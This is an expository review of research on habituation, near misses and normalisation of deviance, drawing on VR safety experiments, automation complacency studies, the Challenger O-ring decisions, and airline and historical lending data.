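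Zohar and Erev drew a similar lesson from safety programmes that worked and others that failed. They argue that the successful programmes gave workers frequent, immediate and personally meaningful rewards for working safely, large enough to outweigh both the inconvenience of taking precautions and the benefits of skipping them.

Heavier penalties can make choices less safe, even when the penalties are frequent. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, gave people one safe option and two risky ones, and taxed the more attractive risky option. A moderate tax led to safer choices, but too high a tax made choices less safe again, possibly because it pushed people into the other risky option. Similarly, a worker fined for climbing without a harness might start using an unsteady ladder.

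### When other people's recklessness matters

At work, one person's carelessness can hurt a careful colleague. Plonsky and colleagues modelled this with an online game that groups of four people played for 60 rounds. A "reckless" choice gained 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.22 points per choice. A "responsible" choice always gave zero if nobody was reckless, but if anyone was, it had the same 2% chance of losing 60 points. The players knew all the odds and saw neutral labels for the two choices.

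Participants chose the reckless option 91% of the time. This is weaker evidence of underweighting than it appears, because once one member of a group is reckless, the others lose an average of 1.2 points a round if they choose responsibly and only 0.22 if they choose recklessly, so it makes sense for them to be reckless too. The recklessness also did not come mostly from experience, since the rate was already 85% in the first ten rounds and rose to 93% in the last ten.

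A more informative version of the experiment added a third option, which represented using a health app during an epidemic. If nobody was reckless, choosing the app gained 2 points 90% of the time and lost 19 otherwise, an average of −0.10. The app was always worse on average than the responsible option, and more variable, so a cautious player had no reason to choose it. Players chose it 62% of the time, and reckless choices fell to 16%. They preferred the option that was usually best, although they knew it occasionally led to large losses. Plonsky and colleagues acknowledge that some players may instead have been seeking the largest possible prize. A second experiment that allowed more time for each choice gave similar results, with 74% reckless choices without the app and 14% with it.

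They then tried the idea in an Israeli nursing home whose managers wanted staff to use a contact-tracing app during the COVID-19 pandemic. Despite repeated appeals, only about 19% of employees used it on an average day. The managers then let users skip most of the queue for temperature checks at the entrance, which saved them a few minutes a day. Average daily use rose to 74% and stayed high for the four weeks recorded. The study had no second nursing home for comparison, but the managers increased use of the app without having to persuade staff that the virus was more dangerous than they had thought.

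## Experiments on attention to repeated hazards, warnings and reliable machines

Participants in the experiments on rare losses made a decision with every click, but a road worker who fails to look round at a reversing lorry may not have decided anything. In many fatal accidents between construction vehicles and workers on foot, the vehicle was moving at less than 10 mph and its alarm was working. Some researchers have therefore measured attention directly, by recording where people look, how soon they look, and how strongly their brains respond to a sound they have heard many times.

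### How to recognise habituation

Thompson and Spencer listed the characteristics of habituation in 1966, and Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces their list. According to the list, the response to a repeated stimulus usually declines exponentially, so it falls fastest at first. If each beep of an alarm reduced the remaining response by a tenth, about 35% of the original response would be left after ten beeps.

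Rankin and colleagues revised the list of habituation's characteristics in 2009, and *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) summarises all ten. A habituated response recovers at least partly after a rest. It also returns when a different stimulus interrupts the series, which is called dishabituation. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so a person who ignores one alarm may still jump at another. The table applies these characteristics to a worker who no longer turns round when he hears a reversing alarm.

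| Test | If he has habituated | If he is tired | If he now believes the alarm is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give him a week off | Response partly returns | Response returns | Response stays weak |
| Sound a different alarm | Response is strong | Response is weak | Depends on what he thinks it means |
| Startle him with an unrelated bang, then sound the old alarm | Response partly returns | Response stays weak | Response stays weak |

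People habituate faster to stimuli that are frequent or faint, and may not habituate at all to very intense ones. The response also declines faster once it has declined and recovered several times, so a worker who startles at the alarm every Monday might stop startling a little sooner each week. Some of the decline can last for days or weeks.

Habituation and belief are not always easy to separate. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the place where it developed. A worker might stop noticing an alarm on his usual site, then notice it again on a new one. He would also do this if he had come to trust the drivers on his usual site.

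### Sweeping a virtual road

In *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*, Kim, Anderson and Ahn (2021) had 32 students work on a road-repair site in virtual reality. The researchers first showed them a safety video and told them to watch for approaching equipment. Each student then wore a headset and cleared debris with a real broomstick, whose movements the simulation copied. Behind the student, a street sweeper drove forward with its alarm beeping, reversed at a set distance, and came forward again. Trucks passed in the next lane.

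Sensors in the headset recorded where the students looked. The checking rate was the share of the vehicle's approaches during which a student looked at it. The checking distance was the vehicle's distance when the student first looked at it, rescaled so that 0 was that student's shortest distance and 1 the longest. Checking distance fell by 0.023 a minute, which over 20 minutes would be a drop of nearly half the student's range. However, time explained only 16% of the variation in checking distance, and four students never looked at the vehicle in the first session.

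If a student ignored more than 11 approaches, the vehicle kept coming and ran the student over, with sound, vibration and a first-person view of the collision. After about 15 minutes, a truck could also reverse into the student's lane. Students could avoid either accident by getting out of the way, but 24 of the 32 failed to. All of them repeated the task a week later.

| First session | Approaches checked, first session | Approaches checked, a week later | Had an accident a week later |
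|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (24 students) | 38% | 70% | 10 |
| No accident (8 students) | 71% | 78% | 6 |

The rise from 38% to 70% is large, but the researchers did not choose at random who had an accident; the program mostly selected students who were not looking. Some of them were probably having an unusually inattentive day and would have done better the next week anyway. A fair test would compare them with equally inattentive students who had no accident. The study also cannot show how much of the effect wore off during the week, because the first session ended at the accident and nobody measured checking straight afterwards.

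Attention still declined in the second session. Checking distance fell by about 0.014 a minute among students who had already had an accident and by 0.022 among the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Accidents are a poor measure of attention, because six of the eight students who had avoided an accident in the first week had one in the second, even though their group checked more often than before. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the practice session had not taught anyone how to dodge.

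### Why people stopped looking

When the researchers asked the students why they had stopped checking, most said they were concentrating on the debris and thought the vehicles were moving normally and posed no threat. Road workers in a later experiment similarly said they had begun to think that the vehicle was repeating a cycle and would not hurt them (Kim, Yan and colleagues, 2022, *Road Construction Workers' Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness*).

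The participants were right about the cycle until the program broke it, but they had seen very little evidence that it would continue. Ten harmless approaches rule out only accident rates above about 26% per approach. On a real road, that would be a very poor reason to turn one's back. A collision in a headset does no harm, so participants may have been less careful.

These explanations suggest that the decline came at least partly from a change in what participants believed. The simulated accident is therefore hard to interpret because it is both a strong new stimulus and proof that the vehicle can hit people. Checking could recover afterward through dishabituation or through what participants learned about the vehicle. An unrelated shock, such as a clap of thunder, could help separate the two causes, since it would give participants no information about the vehicle.

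The experiment with road workers also tested which workers stop looking soonest. The researchers recruited 35 workers from an American construction company, but two dropped out with motion sickness. This time the accident happened if a worker ignored more than three of the last five alarms, and 21 of the remaining 33 workers had an accident. Before the task, the workers filled in a questionnaire about how much they seek new and intense experiences. Part of it measured boredom susceptibility, a low tolerance for routine and repetition.

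Workers who were more easily bored checked less often, with a correlation of about −0.5. Each extra point on the ten-point boredom scale was associated with a checking rate about 11 percentage points lower and nearly double the odds of an accident. The other three parts of the questionnaire, including thrill seeking, did not predict checking. Easily bored workers also let the vehicle get closer over time, while the average decline in distance across all workers was not quite statistically significant. The effect of repetition may therefore vary considerably between people.

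### Brain responses to an alarm

Kim's team accepted that the students might have been watching the vehicle only because they now knew it could hit them. In *Virtual accident curb risk habituation in workers by restoring sensory responses* (Kim, Grégoire and colleagues, 2023), they looked for a change in how the brain handles the alarm itself. They gave the sweeping task to 31 experienced construction workers, and 20 of them had the accident. The delay between the alarm and the worker's first look grew almost four times as fast among those 20 as among the other 11, though the difference just missed statistical significance. A week later, the workers who had been in the accident were checking far more often, while the others had not changed.

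The researchers also played the workers an alarm and a matched control sound before the first session and after the second, while recording electrical activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The EEG analysis covered 19 workers. In the first recording, their brains responded less to the alarm than to the control sound between 540 and 660 milliseconds after the sound began. In the second, this difference was gone. Between 220 and 420 milliseconds, the response to the alarm was weaker in both recordings, and the change between them could have been chance.

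The EEG result is harder to explain as deliberate vigilance, since the workers were only listening and had no vehicle to watch. But only three of the 19 had avoided the accident, too few to show whether the change came from the accident or from a second week with the same task and sounds. The original gap also need not come from years on building sites, since the two sounds may have differed in some other relevant way.

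### Repeating the accident

If one simulated accident restores attention, safety trainers might want to repeat it regularly. In *Impact of Repeated Virtual Reality Safety training*, Umair, Seo and Koo (2024) had 45 doctoral students in Hong Kong cross virtual scaffolding on a high-rise building once a week for three weeks. Students without a helmet could be hit by a falling object, and those without a harness could fall. Unlike the road-work experiments, this one measured perceived risk, using a questionnaire before the first session and after every session.

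The average score rose from 5.18 to 5.70 after the first session, then fell to 5.22 after the second and 4.97 after the third. The last score was not significantly different from the initial 5.18, so the gain from the accident had disappeared within two weeks. Umair and colleagues conclude that students became habituated to the training. This is consistent with one of the characteristics of habituation on Rankin's list, which is that a stimulus that restores a response does so less each time it is used.

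But the scores may also have dropped because the students learned the task. Someone who now puts on the harness every time has good reason to think a fall less likely. A comparison group that repeated the training without accidents would have helped to show whether the scores dropped because of the accidents, the practice or answering the same questions again.

Some evidence suggests that virtual training changes behaviour on real roads. Texas A&M University's *Can virtual reality and AI help construction workers avoid accidents?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers observed highway workers in live work zones after virtual training. The workers spent more time looking towards approaching traffic after the training. However, people who know they are being watched might do the same for a while after any safety course.

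### Fear on a virtual plank

Fear can also fade with repetition. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) had 160 people ride a virtual lift up a tall building 15 times. Before each ride, participants rated their anxiety and excitement from 0 to 10. At the top, the door opened onto a narrow plank, and they had 20 seconds to walk as far along it as they liked or stay where they were. A real plank lay under their feet on the laboratory floor.

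Over the 15 rides, people walked further along the virtual plank, and their reported anxiety fell by about 0.06 standard deviations per ride, or more than 0.8 in total. People whose anxiety fell faster also tended to increase their risk-taking faster, but their initial anxiety made no difference. Better balance can't explain the longer walks, because when the researchers put the plank at ground level for another 30 people, 29 walked to the end on their first attempt. Only eight of the 159 people analysed in the main experiment did so.

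The link between fading anxiety and growing risk was modest (a standardised coefficient of about 0.25), and Haj-Ali and colleagues stress that it is a correlation. Excitement faded at about the same rate as anxiety and also predicted risk-taking, so people may have gone further because they were less afraid, because they were bored, or both. Nearly half also stepped off the plank at least once and learned that the fall did them no harm. Even those who never stepped off knew that they were standing on a laboratory floor, so as their fear faded, it came closer to matching the actual danger. A scaffolder's fear might fade in a similar way even though a fall would still be just as deadly.

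### Security warnings that change their appearance

Computer users see warnings far more often than most workers hear alarms, and most of those warnings are not followed by any harm. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018) showed people security warnings on each day of a five-day working week. They tracked eye movements and measured changes in blood flow in the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Attention to the warnings fell over the week but partly recovered from one day to the next, as expected with habituation.

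Attention fell much less for the warnings that kept changing their appearance. This helps to separate habituation from belief. If people had ignored the warnings only because they believed such warnings are usually false, a new colour or layout should have made little difference, since it is not evidence of whether the threat is real.

The same team then ran a field experiment with people installing apps on their phones. Over three weeks, the participants became less likely to heed warnings about what an app would be allowed to do. Those who saw warnings with a varying design continued to heed them more often than those who saw the standard design. Heeding a warning is not always the right choice, though. If nearly all the apps were safe, some of the people who stopped paying attention had correctly learned that the warnings rarely indicated danger.

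### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Some practitioners monitor a machine that checks for faults. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the system's detection rate stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

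After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose system varied. The system's average quality doesn't easily explain this, because the second group used the system at both high and low reliability. People seem to have paid less attention to the system when its performance was steady, much as they do with a security warning that never changes.

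When people had nothing else to do, they did very well at catching the malfunctions the system missed, however reliable the system was. If repetition alone had weakened their response to the display, they should have overlooked malfunctions in that condition too. The problem seems to lie in how people divide their attention among several tasks. It is reasonable for an operator to spend more time on steering when the system catches 18 of every 20 malfunctions, leaving two to find, than when it leaves ten. The mistake is checking the display so seldom that those two go unnoticed, which matters most if one of them could bring down the aircraft.

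A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found this complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that it "cannot be overcome with simple practice". The review explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. On that account, an operator can miss a failure without having formed any view about how likely failures are. The same is true of an engineer who approves an AI agent's actions all day while doing other work.

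### Twenty minutes and twenty years

The experiments with changing warnings and varying automation give good evidence that sameness causes attention to fall, because researchers assigned those conditions. The road-work experiments give weaker evidence, since participants were also getting tired and more absorbed in their sweeping as the vehicle kept approaching. But all of these experiments lasted between half an hour and a few weeks, and many of the participants were students. A miner's career is hundreds of times longer and includes nights, weekends and holidays when his response can recover.

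In Kim's experiment on boredom, road workers' years of experience did not predict how often they checked the vehicle. If years of hearing reversing alarms dulled attention, the more experienced workers should have checked less. But only five of the 35 workers recruited had worked for ten years or more, and the analysis also adjusted for age, which rises with experience, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

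Kim and his colleagues have since used EEG to compare construction workers with people who had never worked in construction. According to Texas A&M University, the workers' brains still detected the alarms at a basic sensory level but seemed to give less attention to them as warnings. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that years of hearing alarms may reduce attention to them. However, the two groups may have differed from the start, because people who find constant beeping unbearable may not stay in road construction. A weaker brain response also doesn't show how likely workers think they are to be run over.

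## Accident investigations and studies of near misses

The attention experiments lasted a few weeks at most, whereas the people responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets faced the same hazard on flight after flight for almost five years and recorded their reasons for continuing to fly. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published many of the memos and test results, along with testimony from those involved.

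### How engineers and managers read each safe return

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a back-up, sealed each joint between segments (a field joint), and similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. Putty was supposed to protect the rings, and neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch them. But a 1977 test showed that pressure inside the booster opened the joints slightly when it should have closed them. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design "completely unacceptable", while Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems.

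| Flight | Damage to the rings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring in a field joint | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA flew again, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas passed primary rings in both boosters and heated a back-up ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
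| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its back-up held but lost 0.032 inches | Marshall's booster manager imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle erosion, and gas past the primary rings of two field joints | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight |

After shuttle flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA and Thiokol treated the difference of 0.005 inches as a safety margin. The damage on flight 51-B was nearly twice the calculated maximum. NASA and Thiokol explained this by concluding that the ring had never been able to seal, and that putty had hidden the fault during a low-pressure leak test. They therefore relied on a higher test pressure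 for later nozzles.

Higher test pressure blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As Marshall raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at Thiokol and managers at NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that the rings passed the test.

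The space shuttle returned safely from 24 flights before the Challenger accident, but this was weak evidence of safety because it could rule out only very high loss rates. Damage to the O-rings on some of those flights was stronger evidence about the risk, because under the design there should have been none.

A shuttle's safe return with an eroded ring should make an engineer much more worried about the next flight, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that a sound joint destroys 1 shuttle in 10,000 and has an eroded ring on 1% of its safe flights, while a flawed joint destroys 1 in 50 and has an eroded ring on half of its safe flights. An engineer who initially gives the joint a 1% chance of being flawed should put the risk of losing the next shuttle at about 1 in 3,300. If that shuttle returns safely with an eroded ring, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the joint is flawed to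 33%, and the risk of losing the shuttle on the following flight to about 1 in 150.

The managers also misread the effect of cold. Challenger's joints were at 31°F at launch. The night before, the managers had compared the temperatures only of earlier flights with damaged rings and had seen no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission noted that when the undamaged flights were included, damage had occurred on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of these flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was less than 1 in 250.

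### Two estimates a thousand times apart

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, a rate far closer to the engineers' figure.

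The engineers disagreed, though. For the main engines alone, those at Marshall put the risk at 1 in 300, and those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, at 1 in 10,000. NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman objected to the argument that a risk was acceptable because earlier flights had survived it. He wrote that in Russian roulette, surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". He also criticized officials for claiming a "safety factor of three" because gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which it failed in an experiment. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. Nobody understood why the depth of the erosion varied, so it could have been three times as deep on the next flight.

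The gap between the estimates doesn't fit a simple version of the familiarity claim. If contact with a hazard lowers perceived risk, the engineers who handled the burned rings should have given lower estimates than the managers. Weyman and Clarke found a similar pattern in coal mines, where the people closest to the hazard saw the most risk. But the managers may not have believed their own figure. Feynman suggested that they might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to protect its funding, or that they sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

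### Lower perceived risk or a new standard

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), explaining the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, argue that repeated success and gradual acclimatisation change how likely decision-makers think future success is. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep "fine-tuning" the system as they try to learn from experience, for instance by trimming a safety margin that seems unnecessary. This makes failure more likely, and the fine-tuning continues until something serious goes wrong.

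A clean record can be especially misleading when an organisation treats each success as a reason to cut its safety margins. Suppose the first flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and the cuts after each success raise the risk of the next flight by 20%. The organisation still has about a 67% chance of completing 24 flights safely, but the risk on the 25th is about 8%, eighty times the initial risk. Each cut makes the earlier successes a worse guide to the next flight, because those flights had wider margins.

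The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published a study of the launch decision in 1996, calls the process normalisation of deviance. A group finds a departure from what its safety rules or design allow, analyses it, judges it acceptable, and comes to treat it as normal when no disaster follows. The next departure then has to be larger to seem abnormal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which applies the idea to AI companies, stresses that the process "does not require villains". Vaughan (1997), writing in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, advises firefighters to look, before a crisis begins, for the conditions that shape risky decisions.

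Starbuck and Milliken argue that people come to think disaster is less likely, whereas Vaughan argues that the group's standard for acceptable risk changes. In her account, an engineer could put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 throughout and still approve a launch despite erosion that would have stopped one four years earlier, because the group now expects erosion.

The shuttle records contain evidence of both low perceived risk and official recognition of the danger. Michael Weeks, a senior NASA official, recalled that in 1983 people in the programme thought the boosters were "probably one of the least worrisome things we had", which suggests that they perceived little risk. Yet Marshall had just changed the joint's official classification to say that the back-up ring might not work, so that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. Weeks approved a waiver that allowed flights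 to continue, and the managers involved still expected the back-up to work in nearly all cases.

Other decisions suggest the standard had changed. Thiokol's stated resolution of the damage on 51-C was to "accept risk", which acknowledges a danger. In December 1985, its engineer Brian Russell wrote a letter proposing that NASA close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although he was still working on a solution. When the Commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Closing the problem would have ended the flight-by-flight reviews, so a precaution could have been lost even if no one believed the danger had decreased.

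These documents can't settle the disagreement because nobody asked the same people to estimate the risk in both 1981 and 1985. If Vaughan is right, a survey of perceived risk could miss the change, and it would be more useful to ask engineers how much damage would make them stop a launch.

### The engineers who stayed alarmed

Some of the people who knew the seals best grew more worried. Roger Boisjoly, a structures engineer at Thiokol, said that flight 51-C increased his concern because hot gas had turned the grease between two rings jet black. In July 1985, after the inspection of 51-B, he warned his vice-president that they might lose a flight "along with all the launch pad facilities" unless a team worked on the joints immediately. Robert Ebeling, who had worked on solid rocket motors for nearly 25 years, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" He thought that Thiokol should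 ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but told the Commission that he had not said so "to the right people".

The day before the Challenger launch, Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F. Its management then reversed the advice, but its engineers continued to object. According to the Commission, the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice, the engineers' continued opposition, or the recent history of O-ring problems. They can't have become habituated to damage they hadn't heard about. According to *POWER TO EXPLORE*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials.

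A simple habituation account predicts that the engineers who had seen the most burned O-rings would react least to the next one. One could reply that habituation is partly specific to the stimulus, and that the damage on flights 51-C and 51-B was of a new kind. But if habituation can explain both the managers' calm and the engineers' alarm, the case provides little evidence for it.

It is more plausible that the two groups had different experiences. Someone who saw only that the shuttle had landed would regard each flight as a safe exposure to the hazard, while Boisjoly, who saw the blackened grease, regarded the same flight as a partial failure. He hadn't always been so worried. In his July memo he wrote that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure while engineers looked for a solution, and that the damage on 51-B had changed this.

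### Experiments on near misses

The O-ring flights were near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In experiments, researchers can tell only some participants about a near miss, so they don't have to start from a disaster.

In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's mission succeeded, in another it escaped failure by luck, and in the third it failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager who failed.

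The other experiments tested how a near miss affects people's own decisions. Participants ran a simulated mission, entering each day's operations and consulting estimates of wheel damage. Student participants could earn payoffs. In the version shown in Dillon and Tinsley's online companion, everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only one group read a paragraph about a near miss. People with near-miss information chose a riskier option than those without it.

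Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, and that this feeling led to the riskier choices. Barron and Yechiam's students also took risks that were unwise by their own estimates. Dillon and Tinsley's result is more relevant to practitioners, since an engineer could read the correct failure rate in a report and still feel safer after a lucky escape. Some of the effect Dillon and Tinsley found could be sensible learning, because a participant who thought of the failure data as four failures in ten missions could reasonably lower the estimate from 40% to 36% after one more survival.

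*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) offers a related explanation based on four studies. People who focus on the details of the latest case give too little weight to how often such cases end badly (the base rate). For example, an engineer who thinks about how well one particular eroded ring held would pay less attention to how often eroded rings fail.

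Later work found that near misses can make people either less or more cautious, depending on how they interpret them. A 2012 article by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls this a "resilient" near miss, because people conclude that the system held. In a "vulnerable" near miss, people notice how close the event came to causing harm and become more likely to take precautions. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, a resident might conclude either that the city is well placed or that it was lucky. Dillon thinks near misses affect decisions by changing how dangerous the event seems, not how likely people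 think it is.

People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a near-miss scenario. Two engineers could therefore inspect the same eroded ring and draw opposite conclusions partly because of their temperaments.

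### Near misses on the road, on farms and at airlines

Several field studies suggest that near misses make people more careful. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, a column for safety professionals, therefore goes too far in calling the research "unequivocal" that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming. *Time-Varying Risk Aversion* (Shum and Xin, 2022) used data from a mobile phone app and found that drivers became more careful after a near miss. In the paper's preferred analysis, they drove about 13 km less and reduced their use of highways by 43%. This fits Dillon's distinction, because a swerve or an emergency stop is frightening and makes it obvious that a crash nearly happened.

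Being more careful does not always make drivers safer straight away. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss* describes a simulator experiment by the psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Ewa Odachowska in which drivers in busy city traffic were almost three times as likely to crash in a dangerous situation if they had just had a near miss. These crashes could result from shock or distraction, so they are weak evidence about perceived risk.

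*Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of Irish agricultural students, reviews conflicting research on how farmers respond to near misses. In some studies, near misses made some farmers more cautious, though some evidence suggests that this extra caution fades with time. In others, farmers came to think after near misses that severe injury was less likely and that they had more control.

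Airlines are a better test of whether organisations learn. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used regression on American data from 1990 to 2007 to compare each airline with itself at different times. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. A co-author said that airlines learned when a near miss belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*.

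Some of the improvement after accidents could be chance, since an airline tends to do better after an unusually bad year. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two kinds of near miss. The study also measured airlines' safety, not what anyone believed. An airline might ignore a minor incident because its staff feel safe, or because no procedure requires them to investigate it.

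On 5 March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 landed at Burbank, California, broke through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach, which had worked before. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway.

### Drift that ended well

Investigators study Challenger and Flight 1455 because they ended in accidents. Suppose standards slip at 900 of 1,000 organisations, and 1% of those 900 and 1% of the other 100 have a disaster. Investigators would find slipping standards in nine of the ten disasters, even though the slippage made no difference to the risk. To learn whether slipping standards raise the risk, they would also need to examine organisations that had no disaster.

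*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* cites a systematic review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every sector examined, including nuclear power, healthcare and rail. This suggests the process is common, but doesn't show how much it raises the risk of disaster or how often organisations resist it.

Readers may find it hard to allow for such selection even when they notice it. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) ran a large randomised experiment, reported in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*. They showed people successful firms whose founders had all graduated from college or had all dropped out, then asked them to bet on a new firm. The examples influenced participants even though they acknowledged that the examples were biased. A set of disaster stories could mislead readers in much the same way.

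With hindsight, anyone could see which memos mattered after Challenger exploded, but in 1983 Weeks and his colleagues were more worried about other parts of the shuttle. Many of those parts may have had equally alarming histories and caused no accident. The memos were at least written before the accident, so hindsight could not influence them as it could later testimony.

Feynman partly addressed the selection problem by examining systems that had not caused the accident. Challenger's main engines worked perfectly on its last flight, yet he found that NASA had relaxed their safety rules too. Originally, NASA certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that long without failure. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. It then argued that a crack did not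 count as a failure unless the blade broke.

Feynman saw no sign that standards had fallen for the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each new version as if it were a customer, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. The team had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because the software had worked for so long. The programmers had the same run of safe flights as the booster team, so the run alone can't explain why the booster team's standards slipped. Perhaps the tests helped by producing visible failures that hurt nobody. But these are only three systems, and Feynman looked for falling standards elsewhere after he had found them in the boosters.

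A more systematic approach is to count near misses before a disaster happens. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes how analysts of nuclear power and other critical industries record accident precursors and weight each by the probability that it would have become an accident. A hundred precursors that each had a 1% chance of becoming an accident would count as one expected accident, even if nobody was hurt.

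Deciding how much weight to give near misses can be difficult. Madsen and his colleagues cite a month of surveillance at four airports in which no aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. This happened 21 times in 253,360 encounters between aircraft at Atlanta and six times in 64,607 at Minneapolis–St Paul. Georgetown University reports that near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta, but these counts give Atlanta a slightly lower rate, about 8 per 100,000 encounters compared with 9. The rate at Memphis was about 30. A month without collisions is not enough to show whether a high rate means that an airport is dangerous or that its controllers are skilled at keeping aircraft close together.

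## Natural experiments on lenders, executives and householders after a disaster

If safe exposure to a hazard lowers perceived risk, a nearby disaster should raise it, and the increase should fade as years pass without another. Natural experiments can test this without the selection problem that affects worker surveys, because homeowners don't choose when a river floods.

### Lenders who nearly lost money

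In eighteenth-century Amsterdam, wealthy people often lent money to speculators and took company stock as security. They protected themselves with a "haircut", the part of the stock's value that they would not lend against. At a 20% haircut, a speculator who put up stock worth 100 guilders could borrow 80, and the stock could lose a fifth of its value before it was worth less than the loan.

A syndicate led by the Van Seppenwolde brothers borrowed heavily in this way to buy stock in the British East India Company. The price kept falling, and just after Christmas 1772 the syndicate went bankrupt. Its lenders had to sell the stock in a poor market. They all got their money back, though many had only 2% or 3% to spare.

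*Leverage and Beliefs* (Koudijs and Voth, 2016) compares these exposed lenders with others who had never lent to the syndicate or had already been repaid, using notaries' records of 418 loans from 1770 to 1775. The table shows average haircuts on East India Company stock.

| Lenders | Before Christmas 1772 | After Christmas 1772 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the bankruptcy | 20.7% | 26.1% |
| Not exposed | 21.1% | 19.3% |

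The two groups started out almost the same and ended up about seven percentage points apart. Everyone in the market could read about the bankruptcy, so public news alone can't explain why only one group became more cautious. Lost wealth can't explain it either, because the exposed lenders lost nothing.

The evidence from after the crisis is limited, because exposed lenders made only 41 new loans and the others made 15. Exposed lenders might also have ended up with riskier borrowers. Koudijs and Voth checked this by looking at three borrowers who took loans from both groups after the crisis. Exposed lenders still demanded haircuts about five points higher on average from these borrowers.

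The exposed lenders' caution may have been sensible, and the lenders who carried on as before may have been the ones who made the mistake. In the half-century before the crisis, the stock had lost at least 20% of its value within six months only about 1% of the time. Between January 1770 and January 1773, it did so over 7% of the time.

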